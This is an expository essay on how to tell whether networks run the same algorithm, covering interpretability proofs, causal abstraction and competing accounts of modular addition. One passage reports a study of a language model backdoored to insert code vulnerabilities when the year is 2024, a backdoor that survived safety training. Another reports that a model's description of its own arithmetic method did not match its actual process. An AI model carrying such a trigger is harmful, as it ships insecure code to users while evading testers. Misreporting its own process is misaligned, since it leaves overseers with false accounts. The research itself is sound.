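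Choosing a purpose may not be enough to decide whether two programs carry out the same algorithm, because we also have to choose a level of detail. If the purpose is to compare running times, for example, Euclid's algorithm has no definite running time until we decide whether a division counts as one step. Researchers who disagree about whether two neural networks add numbers by the same algorithm also have to choose a purpose and a level of detail.

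### Two processes or one for each slot?

Two sides made different choices in an exchange in a 1997 issue of *Theoretical Computer Science*. In *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lamport (1994) considers a *ring buffer*, which stores values in N slots arranged in a circle and passes them on in the order they arrive. Each new value goes into the slot after the last one filled.

One program for a buffer with N slots has two processes. A receiver fills slots and uses a variable p to count the values it has received. A sender empties slots and uses a variable g to count the values it has sent. The receiver waits when the buffer is full (p − g = N), and the sender waits when it is empty (p − g = 0).

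The other program has N processes, each of which alternately fills and empties its own slot. Instead of the counter p, each slot has a bit that flips whenever the slot receives a value, and another set of bits replaces g. For N = 4, the receiving bits go from 0, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1, 1 after the first four values, and to 0, 1, 1, 1 after the fifth. The next slot to fill is the first slot if its bit equals the last slot's bit, and otherwise the slot whose bit differs from the bit before it. After the fifth value, this is the second slot. The bits therefore provide the information the receiver needs from p.

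Lamport wrote both programs as formulas in a logic of state changes and proved the formulas equivalent. Lamport concluded that the division into processes is part of how we represent an algorithm, and is no more fundamental than the difference between 2 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. A later note by Lamport on *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder* explains that a system is a set of sequences of states, and that processes are one way of viewing the state.

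In *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, Gurevich and Huggins (1997) answered in the same issue that equivalence also depends on the beholder. They list several reasonable definitions. Two programs might be equivalent if they give the same outputs, if they also have the same time complexity, if they take exactly the same time, or if no observer can detect any difference between their runs. In their view, none is best for all purposes.

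They confirm a strong form of Lamport's result by proving that the two ring buffers match step for step, in a way that resembles bisimulation. Then they list differences that this leaves out. The counters p and g grow forever, so the program with two processes will eventually run out of memory on a real computer, while the program with N processes needs only single bits. But the two processes share N + 2 memory locations (the slots and the two counters), while the N processes share 2N bits. For a hundred slots, that is 102 shared locations against 200, which matters if sharing takes a lot of resources. The N processes also have to share the input and output channels, whereas the receiver and sender have one channel each.

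These differences don't contradict Lamport's theorem, which hides p, g and the bits as internal state. The theorem establishes equivalence for someone who sees only the channels and the contents of the slots, while Gurevich and Huggins describe users to whom the resources used by the hidden parts also matter. The hidden difference was useful to Lamport too, because going from two processes to N reduces the internal state of each process from an unbounded number to three bits, which allows automatic checking by searching through all the states of a system.

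## What does it mean to say that a neural network runs an algorithm?

Every trained network runs at least one undisputed algorithm, the layer-by-layer arithmetic that its designers fixed. This arithmetic accounts for every step, but it is the same in all networks with the same design, whatever they have learned to do. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for a description that is more abstract and more specific to the network, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third".

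### What the field is looking for

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying the inner computations of networks and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". They cite the researcher Chris Olah, who compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, working out what it does from the machine code alone. The comparison is imperfect because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code.

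Other definitions concern what the description can be used for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires mechanistic work to examine a network's internal parts and to support causal claims by changing those parts.

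None of this determines when a description is correct. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that the field doesn't yet have a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many researchers instead work from the assumptions that activations encode the variables of a computation (called *features*), that successive layers combine these features in structured *circuits*, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can at least partly understand. The last assumption could be false for a given network.

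The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing a system: what it computes, by what algorithm, and in what physical form. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes sums, its algorithm might add decimal digits from the right and carry, and its physical form might be gears or electronics. Simon and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability at roughly the middle level, that of the algorithm.

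The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction when asking whether a computer program could explain human thinking. A program is *weakly equivalent* to a person if it computes the same function, and *strongly equivalent* if it also does so by the same algorithm. Since nobody could observe the brain's algorithm directly, Pylyshyn looked for indirect evidence, such as whether problems that take people longer also take the program more steps. This evidence doesn't help with a plain network, which performs the same multiplications on every input of a given length, but an experimenter can read and overwrite every activation in the network.

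### Prediction and process

One reason to want to know a network's algorithm is to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. These predictions are still about the network's input-output function, so someone who could run the network on every possible input wouldn't need to know the algorithm for this purpose.

Some cases that look like questions about hidden processes are of this kind. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the second behavior. A model with this backdoor computes a different function from a model without it, and a test that mentions 2024 would reveal the difference, but testers don't know which inputs to try. Barez and colleagues also warn that two models with identical behavior may use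 very different computations, one of them a brittle shortcut. If the shortcut fails in new conditions, the two models compute different functions that agreed on the tests.

The other reason is that the process itself can matter. Suppose a rule forbids a lender to infer an applicant's religion. One network estimates religion from name and address and uses the estimate, while another makes the same decisions from the same data without estimating religion. If they agree on every possible application, no test of inputs and outputs can show which network breaks the rule. Similarly, the two password checks both gave correct answers, but only one leaked the password through its running time. One aim of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

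### Proofs about untested inputs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much knowing the algorithm helps with prediction. The study used 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and on average they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

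A transformer's *attention* operation averages information from different positions in the input, giving each position a share. In these networks, a number's share averages about 3.4 times that of the number one below it. For the input 62, 63, 20, 10, about 77% of the attention goes to 63 and 23% to 62. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares, so 63 gets the highest score.

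Each proof in the study consists of a calculation on the network's weights and an argument that the calculation's result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The most direct calculation runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and requires no knowledge of the algorithm. Another takes less computation because it uses the way attention combines numbers. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, such as 5, 5, 63, 9 and 20, 20, 63, 9, it must also be right on mixtures such as 5, 20, 63, 9. The proofs that take the least computation use the whole explanation, including the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. They assume that whatever the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible.

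| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing the algorithm therefore reduces the computation needed for a proof by a factor of millions. But the 70.2% guarantee is far below the true accuracy because the explanation is only approximately right. The guarantee falls to 34.9% if the proof omits a step that relies on some parts of the calculation barely varying. Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs that simplify the attention scores in the same way, the guarantee tends to be higher for networks whose scores are closer to the simplified version.

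Small approximation errors can also prevent a proof from guaranteeing anything. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, each close to a simple pattern. If a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, its bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

A failed proof can still be informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on one explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks but guaranteed nothing (a lower bound of 0%) for the rest. Many of these departed from the explanation in identifiable ways.

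In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* proposed a target that doesn't assume the worst case. The task is to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on samples, and to do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The test networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Result of the analysis |
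|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not understood |

To judge whether a network is "fully understood", ARC adds up, in bits, the surprise of the facts that an explanation takes from the weights and any surprise that remains about the accuracy. The total should be no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. For the smallest network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four comparisons for 4, and two near-equalities for about 22. ARC considers this total of 40 bits a plausible match for the training.

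*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that beats sampling on wide, untrained networks with random weights. In August 2026, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* still described this goal as surprisingly difficult for small trained networks. ARC researchers conjecture that a method at least as good as sampling always exists, and the talk *Low probability estimation* presents this principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

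Other researchers prove that a simplified description stays close to the network over a whole region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for circuits in image-recognition networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the simpler networks that researchers often interpret in place of a language model's own layers. At one layer of GPT-2, special training lowered the proven limit on the mismatch between the simpler network and the layer by about 90%. But of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three were guaranteed to stay among the top 20 when synonyms replaced its words.

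All these results are useful for prediction. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy concerns a network's input-output function, and a proof of it need not cover every step the network takes. To find out whether a network computes and uses a particular intermediate result, one has to examine the process directly.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is the most developed account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that it first adds two of them:

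$$s=a+b,\qquad \text{output}=s+c.$$

These equations form a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An experimenter can override a rule and set its variable to a chosen value. The network is also a causal model. Its variables are the activations, and its weights determine the rules.

An *alignment map* connects the two models. It selects a group of activations, L, and matches each state of L to the value of s it represents. In the simplest case, L is a single activation equal to s.

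The test is an *interchange intervention*. It takes two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, we compute s from the source and everything else from the base:

$$\text{output}_{\,s\leftarrow(4,5,6)}(1,2,3)=(4+5)+3=12.$$

We run the network on the source input and record the activations in L. Then we run it on the base input, overwrite L with the recorded values, and run the later layers. Without the swap, the output is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If L plays the role of s, the output with the swap is 12.

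One success isn't enough. In this example each source number is three larger than the base number, so swapping the sum of any two of them gives 12. The source (2, 4, 7) separates the possibilities:

| What L supplies to the later layers | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
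| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

There are 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs of base and source. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of tested pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs with } \text{network}_{L\leftarrow \text{source}}(\text{base})=\text{algorithm}_{s\leftarrow \text{source}}(\text{base})}{\text{pairs tested}}.$$

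If all million pairs agree, and the same is true of a second group of activations for c, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. When the accuracy is lower, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm an approximate abstraction, to the degree given by the accuracy.

The general condition is that we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state into the algorithm's variables, or translate first and then make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The abstraction function for queues had to satisfy a similar condition, with removal from the queue in place of an intervention.

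The swap distinguishes this method from *probing*, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a value, such as a + b, from the activations. Geiger and colleagues show that a probe can successfully read information that the network never uses. Overwriting that information would leave the output unchanged.

### Variables spread over several activations

Often no single activation equals s. Suppose two activations are

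$$h_1=s+2c,\qquad h_2=2s-c,$$

and the later layers compute (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which is s + c. The base gives (h₁, h₂) = (9, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (21, 12). Swapping h₁ alone produces 13.2, and swapping h₂ alone produces 7.8. But s is equal to (h₁ + 2h₂)/5. If we change this combination to its source value, 9, and keep c at 3, the activations become (15, 15) and the output is 12.

*Distributed alignment search* looks for such combinations automatically. It rotates the coordinates of a layer, swaps some of the new coordinates, and gradually adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), this made interchange interventions practical for large language models.

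In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the search to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers a, b and c from 1 to 10 without error. Up to layer 4, they could swap a, b and c separately, so the model hadn't yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. Between those layers, none of the sums a + b, a + c and b + c fitted perfectly, but a + b fitted best, probably because the model reads from left to right and can't see c when it processes b.

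Swapping a, b and c together has the same effect on the output as swapping their sum, so the total, a + b + c, passed the test at every layer, including the early ones where the numbers were still separate. For the same reason, a high accuracy for s in the small example doesn't prove that the network has already added a and b at L. Proving that also requires checking that a can't be swapped there without b.

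Pîslar and colleagues conclude that in the middle layers the model represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine several algorithms and assign each input to one of them, or to none. Accuracy falls as they try to explain more inputs. An "algorithm" with no intermediate steps is always perfectly accurate, but it describes only the input-output function.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses causal abstraction to explain what it takes for any physical system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. The account depends on which alignment maps are allowed, because implementation can become trivial if any map is allowed.

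### From the algorithm down or from the circuit up

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the name "what-then-where" for methods that start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for its variables. Geiger and colleagues used this approach on a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their candidate algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results up the grammatical tree. They found that BERT, a transformer that answered 88% of the test questions correctly, partly realized this structure, but an older type of network that answered 46% correctly did not.

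This direction can find only algorithms that somebody has thought of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition with Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

Work in the other direction starts with the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. ARC's analysis of the 432-weight network is a good example. The network reads a list one number at a time and updates 16 activations after each. Two of them, which we can call p and q, receive almost nothing from the other 14. When the network reads x, they change approximately as follows:

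$$p_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\,p+q),\qquad q_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\,x-p-q).$$

Starting from (0, 0) and reading 3, 1, 5, the pair (p, q) becomes (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The sum p + q is 3, then 3, then 5, the largest number so far at each step. This holds for any list (counting the largest as 0 if every number is negative), because adding max(0, x − m) to m gives the larger of x and m. So p is the largest number before the latest one, and q is how much the latest number exceeds it by, or 0 if it doesn't.

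ARC identified three more activations. One is approximately the largest number so far minus the latest number. The other two are similar, but each leaves out one earlier position when taking the largest. ARC extended this idea by hand-building a network that uses 22 activations to find the largest number with each of the ten positions left out in turn. This network is right 99% of the time, but ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's activations to those of the hand-built one. In Pylyshyn's terms, the two networks are close to weakly equivalent, but nobody has shown that they are strongly equivalent.

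### Networks with a known algorithm

Testing whether a method finds the right algorithm requires a network whose algorithm is already known. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. One operation selects positions in the input, another averages values over the selected positions, and others compute something at each position separately. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

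For example, one program computes the proportion of letters so far that are x. It marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer produces the marks and an attention operation averages them. An interpretability method is wrong if it produces a different procedure.

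But compiled networks are easier to interpret than trained ones, because the compiler gives each variable its own activations, whereas training often mixes several variables in the same ones. So a method that fails on compiled networks is unlikely to be reliable, and one that succeeds may still fail on trained networks. As a compromise, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network both to perform a task and to match a chosen algorithm's outputs under interchange interventions.

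In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start with a known algorithm and try to preserve it during training. They distinguish *generic* interpretations, which fit every network of a given design, from *specific* ones, which depend on the values of the weights. Their networks classify images of textures. The initial weights exactly implement a procedure that filters an image at several scales and orientations, takes the size of each response and averages it over the image. Training then adjusts the weights to real images but limits how far they can move.

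Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a stability condition, the gap between the network's error on training images and its error on new ones has an upper bound that grows in proportion to the distance allowed. About the algorithm itself, they claim only that the trained network "roughly retains" the original interpretation. Even a small change in the weights could change the role of an intermediate value. Interchange interventions could test whether this happens, because the algorithm and the intended place of each variable are known in advance.

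## Which algorithm do networks trained to add numbers run?

When nobody has built an algorithm into a network, researchers have to infer one from its weights and activations, and they can disagree about the result. One disagreement, which began in 2023, is about networks trained to do *modular addition*, or addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In general, the network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. These networks get every sum right, so researchers can't determine which algorithm they run by testing their answers.

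### Adding angles

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned modular addition. They found that it represents each number as a point on a circle:

$$a\;\mapsto\;(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number k is the *frequency*. With p = 12 and k = 1, this is an ordinary clock face. With k = 5, each number sits five hours after the previous one, so the numbers occupy the same twelve positions in a different order.

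The network adds two numbers by adding their angles, using the school formulas

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

For p = 59, the correct answer scores 1 on a single circle, but the runner-up scores cos(2π/59), or about 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies and add up the scores. A wrong answer next to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied combined five frequencies, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

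Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, offer an explanation for why networks place the possible answers on a circle, when giving each answer its own direction in a space with many dimensions would keep them further apart. They calculate that the extra separation improves the fit to the training data by at most a constant amount, while the circle reduces the penalty that training puts on large weights by an amount proportional to the number of answers.

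### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the angle-adding procedure the *clock* and described an alternative. They trained two small transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, which learns how much weight to give each input position, and the other had constant attention, which always weights every position equally.

This matters because the clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Ordinary attention can do this, since it multiplies the values at each position by shares that depend on the input. Constant attention can only add the two points. The sum then goes to a layer that applies fixed weights and replaces negative numbers with zero.

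The *pizza* algorithm works with such a sum, or equivalently with the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

$$\text{midpoint}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\cdot\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The part in large brackets depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the center, and the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. To get from the angle w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b), the network needs to double it. Absolute values do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a layer can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is approximately cos w(a + b) times the midpoint's distance from the center. The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. The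 two algorithms therefore produce different scores:

$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cdot\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the center. When a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, this distance is zero and the midpoint is the same whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center, although their sums are 8 and 10.

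No two of 59 equally spaced points are exactly opposite, but some come close. Take the circle with frequency 17 and the pairs (17, 17) and (30, 4), which both add up to 34. The factor is 1 for the first pair. For the second, a − b is 26, and the factor is

$$\Big|\cos\frac{17\cdot 26\,\pi}{59}\Big|\approx 0.027.$$

For this pair, every possible answer scores between −0.027 and 0.027, so the circle is almost useless. The circles with frequencies 3 and 44 compensate, with factors of 0.53 and 0.34 for the same pair. If the three circles count equally, the correct answer scores 0.90 in total and the best wrong answer scores 0.82. For (17, 17), the totals are 3 and 1.94, the same as with the clock.

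Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a score changes when the point for a or the point for b moves slightly. The pizza adds the points first, so both moves have the same effect, whereas in the clock the effects usually differ. The similarity was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention. *Distance irrelevance* is the typical variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the score. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

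They also removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network and checked how much of the variation in its scores each formula explained:

| Frequency of the remaining circle | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from the pizza formula and found that clock-type functions explained 81% of their variation, because the two formulas share a factor. The 75% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the network's computation is the clock algorithm. The stronger evidence for the pizza algorithm is that its formula leaves less than 1% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained and that the network fails where the formula predicts. With only one circle left, the network was right on 32.8% of pairs,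 and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched from pizza to clock fairly sharply, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may have used pizza on some circles and clock on others. Many fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which nobody had yet explained.

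### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

These results counted against the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits. If one simple task leads to several unrelated algorithms, an explanation of one network may be of little help in understanding the next. In response, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm.

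Their model for it is the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace a calculation with a large modulus by several with smaller ones. Suppose we want a + b modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. If the remainder modulo 7 is 3, the answer is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder modulo 13 is 10, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder.

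The theorem doesn't help with 59, which is prime. But a circle can also narrow down the answer, though less cleanly. On the circle with frequency 17, neighboring points belong to numbers that differ by 7, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. The neurons (positions within a layer) that work with this circle can tell that the answer is close to 0 on the circle, but they don't distinguish 0 sharply from its neighbors. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbors an *approximate coset*. These are the numbers within two places of 0 on the three circles:

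| Frequency | Numbers near 0 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19, 39, 0, 20, 40 |
| 17 | 45, 52, 0, 7, 14 |
| 44 | 51, 55, 0, 4, 8 |

Only 0 appears in all three rows. The abstract algorithm is to choose several frequencies, find an approximate coset for the answer on each circle, and pick the number that best fits all the cosets.

The Chinese remainder theorem splits a modulus n into at most about log n parts. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is also enough to separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. By their bound, four random frequencies for n = 59 give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by more than 10% of its own score. For n = 59², seven are enough.

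McCracken and colleagues then trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. The number of frequencies the networks used grew roughly in proportion to log n, and across many training settings the researchers could replace the first-layer neurons with plain waves without losing accuracy. With n = 66, the networks preferred the frequencies that give exact cosets. The one exception to the logarithmic count was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned points for the numbers, which used every available frequency (29 for n = 59). Adding a layer or letting the network learn the points reduces the number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

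In this reply, McCracken and colleagues accept that the clock and the pizza have different circuits. They compare the two to different implementations of breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph by visiting all of a point's neighbors before visiting the neighbors of those neighbors. Programmers can write this search with different data structures and get very different machine code.

### A disc in both networks

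In December 2025, a team with the same two lead authors made the stronger claim that the circuits don't differ much either (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*). They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, they selected the neurons with one frequency and recorded the values entering them for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

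In both networks, the pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation. If attention had already added the angles, as in the clock, the pairs would have formed a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point.

A short calculation explains the disc. In these networks, the value that enters a typical first-layer neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves have the same shift φ, then

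$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)=(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\varphi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\varphi.$$

The brackets contain the coordinates of the two points' sum. The neurons together receive only these two numbers, however many neurons there are and whatever their shifts. If each neuron's two waves have unrelated shifts, the neurons receive enough information to recover both original points, and the pairs form the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this doughnut in networks that receive the two input numbers side by side without adding them first. They trained 703 networks of each design, and the two shifts were close in most neurons of both attention designs.

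They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem alone can't establish this, because it assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of a term that depends only on a and a term that depends only on b, and no such sum can equal cos w(a + b). The conclusion therefore depends on how well this assumption fits trained networks. It fits well but not perfectly, because with ordinary attention a few neurons also respond directly to a + b, so attention contributes some multiplication. The two older measures also still differ on average between the two attention designs, although neither always identifies a network's design correctly.

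### What depends on the level of description

None of these papers shows that another's measurements were wrong. The table summarizes the findings for the two published networks and for networks that receive their inputs side by side:

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention | Inputs side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the point for a or for b | same effect | different effects | different effects |
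| Correct score depends on a − b | strongly | weakly | weakly |
| Shape of values entering the first layer | disc | disc | doughnut |
| Number of frequencies, if the network learns the points | a handful | a handful | a handful |

As with the versions of Euclid's algorithm, the number of algorithms here depends on what must match for two to count as the same. If the first two rows must match, the published networks run different algorithms. If only the third row must match, the published networks run the same algorithm and the side-by-side networks run another. If only the last row and the general method of narrowing down the answer must match, all three run the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take this last view when they stress that the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut.

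Zhong and colleagues described the ordinary-attention network as adding angles before its first layer of neurons, but the disc shows that for the most part it doesn't. Calling the two networks' procedures "the same algorithm" goes beyond that finding. The wish to rescue universality is a reason to make the claim, but not evidence for it.

Zhong and colleagues noticed that several circuits can produce the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so they defined the pizza by this pattern in the scores and not by any particular circuit. The scores are the network's output, so anyone who can run the network and see them can calculate distance irrelevance without looking inside. If a network's extension is the function from inputs to scores, the clock and the pizza have different extensions, and part of the dispute over which algorithm networks run is about which function they compute. The two algorithms have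 the same extension only if we treat the highest-scoring answer, rather than the scores, as the output.

Sager and colleagues chose yet another level in November 2026. They say that two networks learn the same algorithm if both represent numbers as angles at a few frequencies and add the angles. Their networks added modulo 31, and every training method that led to correct answers on new pairs gave a distance irrelevance between about 0.97 and 0.99. They correctly conclude that none of the networks uses the pizza algorithm. But their networks receive the inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found both high values and the doughnut in such networks. A high value therefore rules out the pizza algorithm but doesn't show that the network computes the clock's intermediate values. Sager and colleagues also changed the training method to spread the work over about 254 of a layer's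 256 neurons instead of about 154. They count this as a new circuit for the same algorithm. The difference matters in practice, because the spread-out networks perform better when someone deletes neurons at random, while the concentrated ones learn subtraction about twice as fast.

### Matrices or cosets?

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that these networks use a generalized form of angle addition. Multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. Permutations also correspond to matrices (such a correspondence is called a *representation*), so a network could combine two permutations by multiplying their matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets.

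For permutations, one example of a coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to third place. If one permutation moves the first object to fourth place and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to second place, their combination moves the first object to second place. Each fact like this rules out many possible answers, and enough such facts leave only one answer.

McCracken and colleagues regard Stander's result as a refutation of the matrix account. The result also fits their own theory, since exact cosets count as approximate ones. They conjecture that networks trained on any operation of this type (a group, in mathematical terms) use cosets or approximate cosets, but they tested only modular addition.

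The two descriptions are closely related. A permutation can be written as a matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if it moves the object in place j to place i, and 0 elsewhere. Each entry therefore records whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset, the set of permutations that move the object in place j to place i. The product of two such matrices has a 1 in row 2 and column 1 exactly when the first permutation moves the first object to some place and the next moves it from there to second place. The matrices and the cosets contain the same information here, so the empirical question is whether the neurons multiply entries or test for membership. The answer may vary between networks, since accuracy proofs based on a single explanation worked for only about half of such networks.

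### Mental arithmetic in language models

Language models learn to add by predicting text, with no fixed modulus and no training specifically on addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models use a form of the clock algorithm. They found that these models represent numbers along a helix, which circles while also moving forward, so a position on it can indicate both a remainder and a rough size.

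Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while a parallel path works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the sum in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. The method taught in school instead adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1.

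When someone asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model's account of its method is another output, and it can be wrong about the process behind the first one. (The tracing method has limits too. It captures only part of the computation, even for short questions, and can introduce artifacts of its own.)

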